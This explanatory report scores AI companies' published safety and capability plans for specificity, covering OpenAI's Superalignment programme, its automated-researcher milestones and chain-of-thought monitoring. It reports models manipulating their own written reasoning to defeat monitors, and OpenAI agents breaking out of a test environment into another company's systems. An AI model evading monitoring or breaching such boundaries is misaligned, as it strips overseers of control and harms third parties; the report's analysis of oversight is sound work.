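# How specifically AI companies describe planned capabilities and planned safety measures

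## What makes a plan specific

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, regularly publish statements about the future. Some describe planned capabilities, such as what a coming system will be able to do or how much computing power the company will have, and by when. Others describe what the company will do to keep such systems from causing severe harm. Critics say the safety statements are less specific, and that a company will name the month of its next research milestone but describe the matching safety work in terms nobody could later check.

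A prominent recent version of this claim appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies, and concluded that the leading companies are advancing at unprecedented speed but "lack credible plans to control it". Its previous edition described a "widening gap" between the companies' ambitions and their control plans, a passage that The Independent quoted. Euronews (2025) reported that analysts who studied that edition found no company with a testable plan for keeping humans in control. Individual researchers had complained earlier. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked the companies to publish their detailed plans, minus the secret parts, so that outsiders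 could criticise and improve them. He thought their published policies were a good step but not detailed enough.

These complaints don't separate different problems. A plan may be missing, vague, or clear but too weak, and the word "credible" covers all three. The institute assesses published strategies for "depth, specificity, and credibility" together, so a low grade could reflect a lack of any of them. None of its 37 indicators measures how precisely companies describe their planned capabilities. To show a gap in specificity between planned capabilities and planned safety measures, both must be measured in the same way.

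### Where companies make these statements

A capability roadmap is usually spread across several sources. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), OpenAI's began on a livestream in October 2025, where chief executive Sam Altman gave September 2026 as a plausible date for "an intern-level AI research assistant" and March 2028 for "a legitimate AI researcher". Both milestones are steps towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

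RSI also matters for safety, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats it as a point where stronger precautions become necessary, and defines that point in two ways. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, so that one year brings what used to take two. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If the effective scale of training had been growing ninefold a year, it would now grow 81-fold.

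That policy is an example of a safety framework, a published company policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and identifies nine recurring parts. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Nine contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine give a schedule for testing. Eight give conditions for halting development. Seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests,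 so that the results do not understate the danger. METR counted whether each part was present, not how precisely it was described, and its count predates the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The safeguards rest on two ideas, alignment and control. Alignment means getting an AI system to hold and act on the goals and values its developers intend. Control means monitoring and restricting a model, with the aim of preventing harm even if it is not aligned. Google DeepMind's researchers rely on both and call them "two lines of defense", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). Control is probably easier to describe precisely, because a company can plant a hundred acts of sabotage and count how many its monitors catch. Companies have no comparable measure of whether a model holds the right goals, and Anthropic warns in its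 policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

Two other kinds of document mainly describe existing systems. A system card is published with a model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report, which Anthropic added to its policy in February 2026, covers the company's models together. It assesses the overall level of risk based on the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause a catastrophe, and the protections in place.

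Executives also give interviews, write essays and testify to legislatures, and what they say may or may not be company policy. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown. Earlier that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

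### Five kinds of sentence

Similar sentences within any one of these documents can create very different obligations. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public page of dated safety goals, includes nearly all of these kinds of obligation.

In a forecast, a company states what it expects to happen. Anthropic (2026) writes that it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. If 2027 passes without this, the company will have been wrong, but it won't have broken a promise. A forecast with a date can still be hard to check. Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to work out what would count as that prediction coming true.

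A goal is an outcome that a company intends to achieve but may miss. For example, Anthropic aims to have, by 1 January 2027, a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report ways around those safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes such targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

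A company that makes a binding commitment gives up the freedom to do otherwise. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as rigorous as they are today. Most such commitments are voluntary, though, so the company can also withdraw them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, an objection that would not apply to a missed goal.

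A law can make a voluntary commitment somewhat more binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but they can change it if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

A conditional rule has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Such a rule needs no calendar date, but how firmly it commits the company depends on how the condition is written. Some companies have added a second condition. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds, but OpenAI reserves the right to adjust those requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

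The most exact sentences in company documents are often reports of past work. For example, Anthropic records that its staff finished an internal study of data retention and sent it to the company's leadership on 29 March 2026. Insiders, at least, can check this statement, but it doesn't commit the company to any future work. Counting such sentences as plans makes safety documents seem more specific than they are. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse observed in *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published how they tested their current models, but not which tests they would run on the next ones.

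The wording of a sentence does not always show which kind it is. Altman's "we think it is plausible" is worded as a forecast, but eleven months later OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal.

### The six-feature checklist

Hastings-Woodhouse also sketched what a real safety plan would contain: particular tests at set times, a score that triggers a particular safeguard, and evidence that both the test and the safeguard work. What she found instead she called a "plan to make a plan". Her sketch suits conditional rules about safety. To compare those with a promise about a data centre or a research milestone takes something more general, and the checklist below is this report's own attempt at it. A statement scores one point for each feature it has:

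- a named object, meaning the system, safeguard or project in question
- a date or, in a conditional rule, a trigger that an outsider could recognise
- a quantity
- a test of success, by which someone could establish whether the company delivered
- named resources or an owner, such as a budget, an amount of computing power or a responsible team
- a stated consequence of failure

The specificity gap is the capability score minus the safety score for statements about the same period. For example, a hypothetical company might say of its planned capabilities, "By June 2028 our Model Z will run on our new two-gigawatt data centre and complete 80 per cent of the week-long programming tasks in a public benchmark," and of its planned safety measures, "As our models grow more capable, we will keep strengthening our monitoring so that people stay in control."

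| Feature | Capability statement | Safety statement |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | Model Z (1) | Monitoring (1) |
| Date or trigger | June 2028 (1) | None (0) |
| Quantity | 80 per cent of tasks (1) | None (0) |
| Test of success | Public benchmark (1) | None (0) |
| Resources or owner | Two-gigawatt data centre (1) | None (0) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | None (0) |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

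The capability statement scores four points higher than the safety statement. The safety statement's phrase "As our models grow more capable" earns no points for timing because it could apply to any month of the company's existence. The capability statement loses one point because the company has not said what it will do if Model Z reaches only 60 per cent.

A statement can include numbers and still not be specific. In 2024, all three frameworks that Hastings-Woodhouse read included a figure for how often testing would happen. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. But none of the companies had settled which tests it would run or what score would require action.

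Plans for capabilities can also lack a test of success. OpenAI's "intern" had a name and a target month from the start, but people could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met the target. According to Ammon News, OpenAI declared the milestone reached and described a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been tracking a stricter milestone that required an "autonomous" system, and put the chance that OpenAI's announcement satisfied it at 43 per cent.

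### Specificity, adequacy and sincerity

Suppose the invented company rewrites its safety statement: "By June 2028 a team of forty will run a monitor over everything Model Z does inside the company. Outside testers will plant acts of sabotage, and if the monitor misses more than one in twenty, we will withdraw the model from internal use." This scores six out of six. If "one in twenty" were changed to "nineteen in twenty", the statement would still score six, even though it would allow the company to rely on a monitor that is close to useless.

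So a poor plan can still score high. xAI's framework has numbers but weak commitments. METR notes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies do, but the framework introduces them as thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Applying the checklist would show that this procedure is missing, but not whether xAI had set the thresholds at the right levels, which is a question for experts in biology, computer security and machine learning.

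Specific wording is poor evidence that a company is sincere. The institute judges that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to practice. A company can also make a promise sincerely and later abandon it. Anthropic said it gave up its unilateral pledge because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The precision of the original pledge does not help readers judge whether that reason is persuasive or convenient.

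A company may be vague because it is being honest about what it doesn't yet know. Anthropic says in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. Inventing such detail would raise a company's score but leave the public less well informed. A company may also keep details private. Anthropic removes some material from its public roadmap, partly to keep it from attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time staff and its board. A low score therefore means that outsiders can hold a company to little, though it may have planned much more in private.

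## OpenAI's Superalignment programme: a safety plan with a deadline and a budget

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured and assigned its chief scientist to the team. Wiblin, head of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, believed this was the best-resourced attempt at the problem anywhere. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

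### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI had published the programme's central idea about a year earlier, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote there that a permanent solution to alignment would probably be very hard to find. They proposed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to hand most of the work over to it.

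OpenAI planned to start with human feedback, a method it was already using, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to an untuned model 100 times its size, and the tuning had used less than 2 per cent of the computing power spent on GPT-3's original training. But the method fails when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, for example when nobody can find every flaw in a large program. So OpenAI was also training models to help people judge. When one model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, people found on average 50 per cent more flaws in them. OpenAI planned for models eventually to do the alignment research, with people mostly reviewing it.

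Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. They gave no deadline or budget and said they did not know when models would be able to contribute. The plan's precise figures all describe finished experiments.

### The technical plan of July 2023

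OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme to pursue the idea. Leike would lead it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and their first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

To build one, the team needed a way to train a model on work that people struggle to judge. Other AI systems would help with the judging, an approach known as scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Even with this help, people could never check everything, so the team also planned to study generalisation, or whether a model that behaves well on the tasks people check also behaves well on those they don't.

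Next the team would validate the model by running automated searches for situations in which it misbehaved and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. The team would then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught the worst of them. If the methods missed one of these, there would be little reason to rely on them to catch a model that had become dangerous by accident.

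OpenAI would then run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that if AI does 99 per cent of the tasks, the same human staff can produce about 100 times as much research, and at 99.9 per cent about 1,000 times as much. The first automated researcher would work out how to align a better version of itself, which would do the same for its successor, until a later version could work on aligning superintelligence. Leike did not know what the final solution would look like, but he hoped it might include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended.

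Filan worried that a system creative enough for this work, and expert in how AI goes wrong, might already be dangerous. OpenAI had listed a similar worry in 2022. Leike thought this was an empirical question and that the team could measure a model's dangerous skills, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare them with its usefulness. The team could also give the model small, separate tasks that require no long-term goals.

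Leike accepted that the same automation could speed up ordinary AI research, but he argued that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was the smaller field. That is right if automation adds the same amount of labour to each field, but if it multiplies the labour in both by ten, the ratio between them doesn't change.

The plan also assumes that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike told Wiblin this was a reason for optimism, but he told Filan that experts disagreed a lot about which research directions were most promising. If experts can't agree about one another's ideas, they may find an AI's ideas just as hard to judge.

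### Scoring the promise

On the six-feature checklist, the 2023 promise does much better than the 2022 plan.

| Feature | August 2022 plan | July 2023 promise |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | AI system that does alignment research (1) | Alignment of superintelligence (1) |
| Date or trigger | None (0) | July 2027 (1) |
| Quantity | None for future work (0) | 20 per cent of computing power secured by July 2023 (1) |
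| Test of success | None (0) | Convincing other researchers, with no method for establishing it (0) |
| Resources or owner | None (0) | Team under Sutskever and Leike (1) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | None (0) |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The 20 per cent counts only once, as a quantity, because naming the leaders already earns the point for an owner. A more generous marker might add a fifth point for the test of success.

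Four points is a respectable score for a capability plan too. If a company announced a new model for July 2027, set aside a fifth of its computing power for it and put its chief scientist in charge, but published no performance target, its plan would also score four. A safety plan can therefore include a date, a budget and a responsible person, even when the underlying science is as unsettled as it was here.

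OpenAI's goal was to solve the problem in four years, though it warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It made a firmer commitment to provide the computing power, which was entirely within its control.

### What OpenAI left undefined

In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community". It did not say who belonged to this community, how many of them had to agree or how anyone would know whether they did. If the team did not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would help people "plan appropriately", but it did not offer to stop building more capable systems. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* called for a pause that same month.

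The budget was also less definite than it looked. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), but OpenAI did not specify the amount in its announcement. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. If a company's computing power grows fivefold, a pledge like this shrinks to 4 per cent of the total. Many people missed this distinction, including Wiblin, who told listeners that OpenAI was giving over 20 per cent of its computational resources, and members of the U.S. Senate (2024), whose letter referred to 20 per cent of the company's computing resources.

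OpenAI did not publish a delivery schedule either, and the team apparently never received one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work, who said the promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points would have arrived in the final year, leaving little time to use them before the deadline.

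### Ten months of work

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the work was directly relevant to the first step of the plan. But according to Kahn's source, a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

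About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received a special allocation of computing power. They said it drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and got far less than 20 per cent. When it asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused.

Five of the sources said that the team's access to computing power became worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

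Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company.

Leike gave his reasons publicly. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported, and thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was getting harder to do. The Decoder reported that he thought OpenAI should put more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of AI.

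More people left over the summer. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) had left.

### Did the computing power arrive?

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. Leike and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, support part of the account under their own names. Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither man gave a figure, so the claim that the team never came close to 20 per cent still depends on the anonymous sources.

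Even if that claim is correct, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment. The commitment ran for four years, and the announcement allowed OpenAI to hold back most of the computing power until the final year, although that would have been a strange way to treat an urgent problem.

In OpenAI's first public response, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote, as Kahn reported, that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work" as each new model raised the stakes. They wanted to focus more on testing models in development than on developing theoretical methods for much more powerful ones. Their statement would score at most one point on the checklist, for naming the testing. In ten months, OpenAI's public description of its work on future systems had gone from four points back to one.

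That summer the senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20 per cent commitment. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). The company and Altman said the commitment covered safety work across OpenAI, rather than the work of a single team.

The 2023 announcement gives them some support, since OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate. If it counts that other work towards the 20 per cent, it is keeping a different and much easier promise. The restated promise also omitted the original four-year limit.

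Specific wording did not protect the programme. Its leaders could leave, managers could reject its requests each quarter, and OpenAI had set no penalty for falling behind. But publishing a number allowed Kahn and the senators to press OpenAI about the 20 per cent. It is hard to imagine a similar inquiry into whether the company had kept "elevating" its safety work. OpenAI's defence relied on the details it had left open, especially who would receive the computing power and when.

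### The 2027 deadline

The four-year deadline is July 2027. In September 2026, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki did not mention the four-year goal.

Pachocki's account suggests that OpenAI will miss the deadline. He wrote that the company has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The first step of the 2023 plan was supposed to address generalisation. Checking a model's alignment is also getting harder. OpenAI's main method has been chain-of-thought monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Pachocki reported that the company can rely on this method less and less. One reason is that models have become better at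 manipulating their own reasoning.

The Superalignment team no longer exists, but Pachocki still wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. OpenAI has since set dated milestones for automating its research in general. Anthropic has studied a narrower question, whether AI agents can retrain models to reduce deception, flattery and other common failures. Its researchers chose these problems partly because many of them have public benchmarks that can be used to measure success. They said it is much harder to judge an AI researcher's work on tasks such as scalable oversight.

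Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, so progress in safety would determine when they could build more capable systems.

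## OpenAI's automated AI researcher: dated milestones and an unsolved safety problem

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 but kept the team's central idea, an AI system that does AI research. In October 2025 it made that system the centre of its research programme and gave two dates for it.

### The livestream of October 2025

In a public livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki presented what they described as internal goals. The transcript is Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba's *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Pachocki said OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher, able to deliver larger research projects on its own, by March 2028.

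He based these expectations on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. He estimated that current models could handle tasks of about five hours, citing their results in programming contests, and expected that figure to keep rising quickly as OpenAI improved its algorithms and let models think for longer. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Even so, The Information called the timetable a "very specific prediction".

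Altman then said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He named seven partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, and showed the first site, in Abilene, Texas. He also wanted OpenAI to build up to adding one gigawatt every week, at about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. At that rate it would add another 30 gigawatts in about seven months. He said explicitly that OpenAI was not yet committing to this, and he gave no date for completing the first 30 gigawatts or for reaching the weekly rate.

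### What "intern" meant

During the questions, Altman said that defining a true automated researcher and setting a date for it was more useful than arguing over definitions of artificial general intelligence. But neither he nor Pachocki gave a testable definition. Pachocki said only that the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Altman wrote in a post on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, which describes the computing power it would use rather than its abilities.

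About six months before the deadline, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had met it. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he distinguishes an intern from a full researcher by how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way, but people couldn't simply tell it to solve alignment. He gave no score or success rate. In March 2026 he was slightly more exact, telling MIT Technology Review that people would be able to give the intern tasks that "would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

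In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its research intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition closely matches what Pachocki had said in March, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing the results. It is easier to satisfy than the livestream description in one respect, because a system could complete well-defined tasks without making the researchers much faster. OpenAI argues in the same post that agents are speeding up its research, but it did not include this in the definition. OpenAI also didn't report whether the intern runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

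The larger omission is that OpenAI never said what share of the multi-day tasks the intern had to complete, or how much help it could have. A system that completed one task in ten would fit the definition about as well as one that completed nine in ten. The milestone had a date from the start and a rough description half a year before the deadline, but no test for whether it had been met. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI also did all the evaluation itself.

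The March 2028 milestone has the same weakness. On the livestream, Pachocki spoke of larger research projects, while The Decoder's account of his plans describes a group of AI agents that can tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in economics and politics. Those are very different standards, and OpenAI has about fifteen months left to say which one it means and how it will check that the milestone has been met.

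### What OpenAI measured

The September post is still unusually detailed about how a company uses AI internally, but most of its figures describe how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents, and only a few how well the agents work.

The most widely quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. OpenAI counted eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday. One agent per person, running around the clock, would produce nearly the same figure. Use had grown fast, since the agents' total running time was lower than the human total before June. But the total includes all the time that agents spend on approaches that fail.

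OpenAI's figure measures effort, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully treats it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Both figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers rather than its own costs. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

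Each researcher running experiments also ran more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had grown a lot over that period, which could explain part of the increase.

The evidence closest to the milestone is OpenAI's data on how often agents complete their tasks. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the results, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few days mentioned in the definition of an intern.

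An AI system can need help and still qualify as an intern, as human interns do, provided the help takes less time than doing the task. OpenAI gave no figure for this comparison. It warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the new bottlenecks. High-level planning still made up a very small part of what the agents produced.

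### Five layers of safety

Pachocki presented OpenAI's approach to safety on the same livestream as the two dates. He divided the problem into five layers, starting inside the model and working outwards:

- value alignment: what the system fundamentally cares about, and what it does when its objectives are unclear or conflict
- goal alignment: whether it follows instructions and works properly with people
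- reliability: whether it handles easy tasks dependably and expresses uncertainty about hard ones
- adversarial robustness: whether it withstands deliberate attacks by people or other AI systems
- systemic safety: security and limits on data and devices, which should hold even if the model is neither clever nor aligned

The last of the five layers consists of control measures. Pachocki considered the first layer the most important long-term question for superintelligence and said that nobody had solved it. He gave no date, target or budget for any of the five. The scheme sorts research problems but doesn't commit a company to making progress on any of them.

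OpenAI also said on the livestream that the nonprofit that controls it would commit $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". Cofounder Wojciech Zaremba described AI resilience as protecting society from the risks and disruption of advanced AI. His example was a rapid response to a pathogen that someone had designed with another company's model. Altman didn't say how the nonprofit would divide the money, and none of the examples involved aligning OpenAI's own systems.

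Pachocki described only one safety technique in detail, chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI rewards the model for good results but tries not to reward or punish what it writes in those steps, because a model punished for writing that it planned to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down. Without that pressure, the model has no direct incentive to hide such plans, and people or other models can look for them in the written reasoning. The method should also scale, because a model that thinks for longer writes more reasoning to check.

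This is why ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Pachocki thought that if users could always see the full text, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be polite and helpful, like any other part of the product. Even in October 2025, he called the method "somewhat fragile".

By September 2026, monitoring models' written reasoning was clearly becoming less reliable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment techniques work. Besides the models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, he gave two causes. The first is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to train many of those interactions, which makes it harder to avoid training the reasoning too. The second is that models have become much more capable without writing any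 reasoning at all. This may be harder to fix, because separating reasoning from conversation more cleanly won't recover steps that a model never wrote down.

Pachocki thought OpenAI might overcome these difficulties, for example by combining the written reasoning with monitors that read a model's internal activity. But he did not publish a figure for how far monitoring had declined, or a level at which OpenAI would stop relying on it. On the same day, OpenAI did publish how much its median researcher spent on agents.

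### An admission and an open-ended promise

OpenAI wrote in the September post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI with aligned systems, and that it could not assume safety research would keep pace. It said it would "respond appropriately" if it found that going ahead posed an unacceptable risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not safeguard well enough. It did not explain what would make a risk unacceptable or who would decide.

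Pachocki is counting on the automated researcher to help with alignment, so the closest thing to a date in OpenAI's alignment plan is March 2028, which comes from the capability roadmap. If OpenAI meets that date, it will get its best help with alignment at the same time as the system that most needs aligning.

Kahn called part of this reasoning circular, because it offers more powerful AI as the defence against powerful AI. Pachocki's argument is stronger than Kahn's criticism suggests if the danger comes from other developers, since defenders may then need systems as capable as the attackers', but it is weaker where OpenAI adds to the danger by pushing the whole industry to move faster. Pachocki also wrote that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and called for safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

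The table scores OpenAI's plan for the automated researcher against its plan for keeping that researcher safe.

| Feature | Automated AI researcher | Alignment and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | Automated AI researcher (1) | Chain-of-thought monitoring (1) |
| Date or trigger | March 2028 (1) | "Unacceptable" risk, as judged by OpenAI (0) |
| Quantity | None for its performance (0) | None (0) |
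| Test of success | None (0) | None (0) |
| Resources or owner | Over 30 gigawatts, shared with other work (1) | None (0) |
| Consequence of failure | None (0) | Slowing or stopping development (1) |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The specificity gap is only one point. A stricter marker would make it two, because OpenAI offers slowing or stopping only as examples of an appropriate response. Either way, the gap is smaller than one would expect from critics' complaints, mainly because the capability milestone is not very specific. That milestone scores lower than the 2023 Superalignment promise, which earned four points. The computing commitments score higher when judged separately, because they have a named object, a quantity, a budget and a test: anyone with access to the sites could add up the finished capacity.

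### The training pause of mid-2026

OpenAI's safety statements are sometimes far more exact than this. The best examples come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It continued some training of Astra, its next major model, but used most of the computing power for those runs to test security and safety improvements. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model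 further. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent over the next week.

OpenAI also reported that other models' GPU use rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall in Astra-class models' use. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing power, they lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50, so the other models must have started with about 290. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that the August restrictions slowed work on one model much more than they slowed training as a whole.

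These figures show that OpenAI can describe safety measures as precisely as it describes its research. But they describe past work and don't commit the company to pausing again. OpenAI was much vaguer about the rest of the pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment. It gives no restart date and does not say how much evidence would be enough.

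The same post contains a much better rule about monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity for every token (fragment of text) it generates, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These search the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

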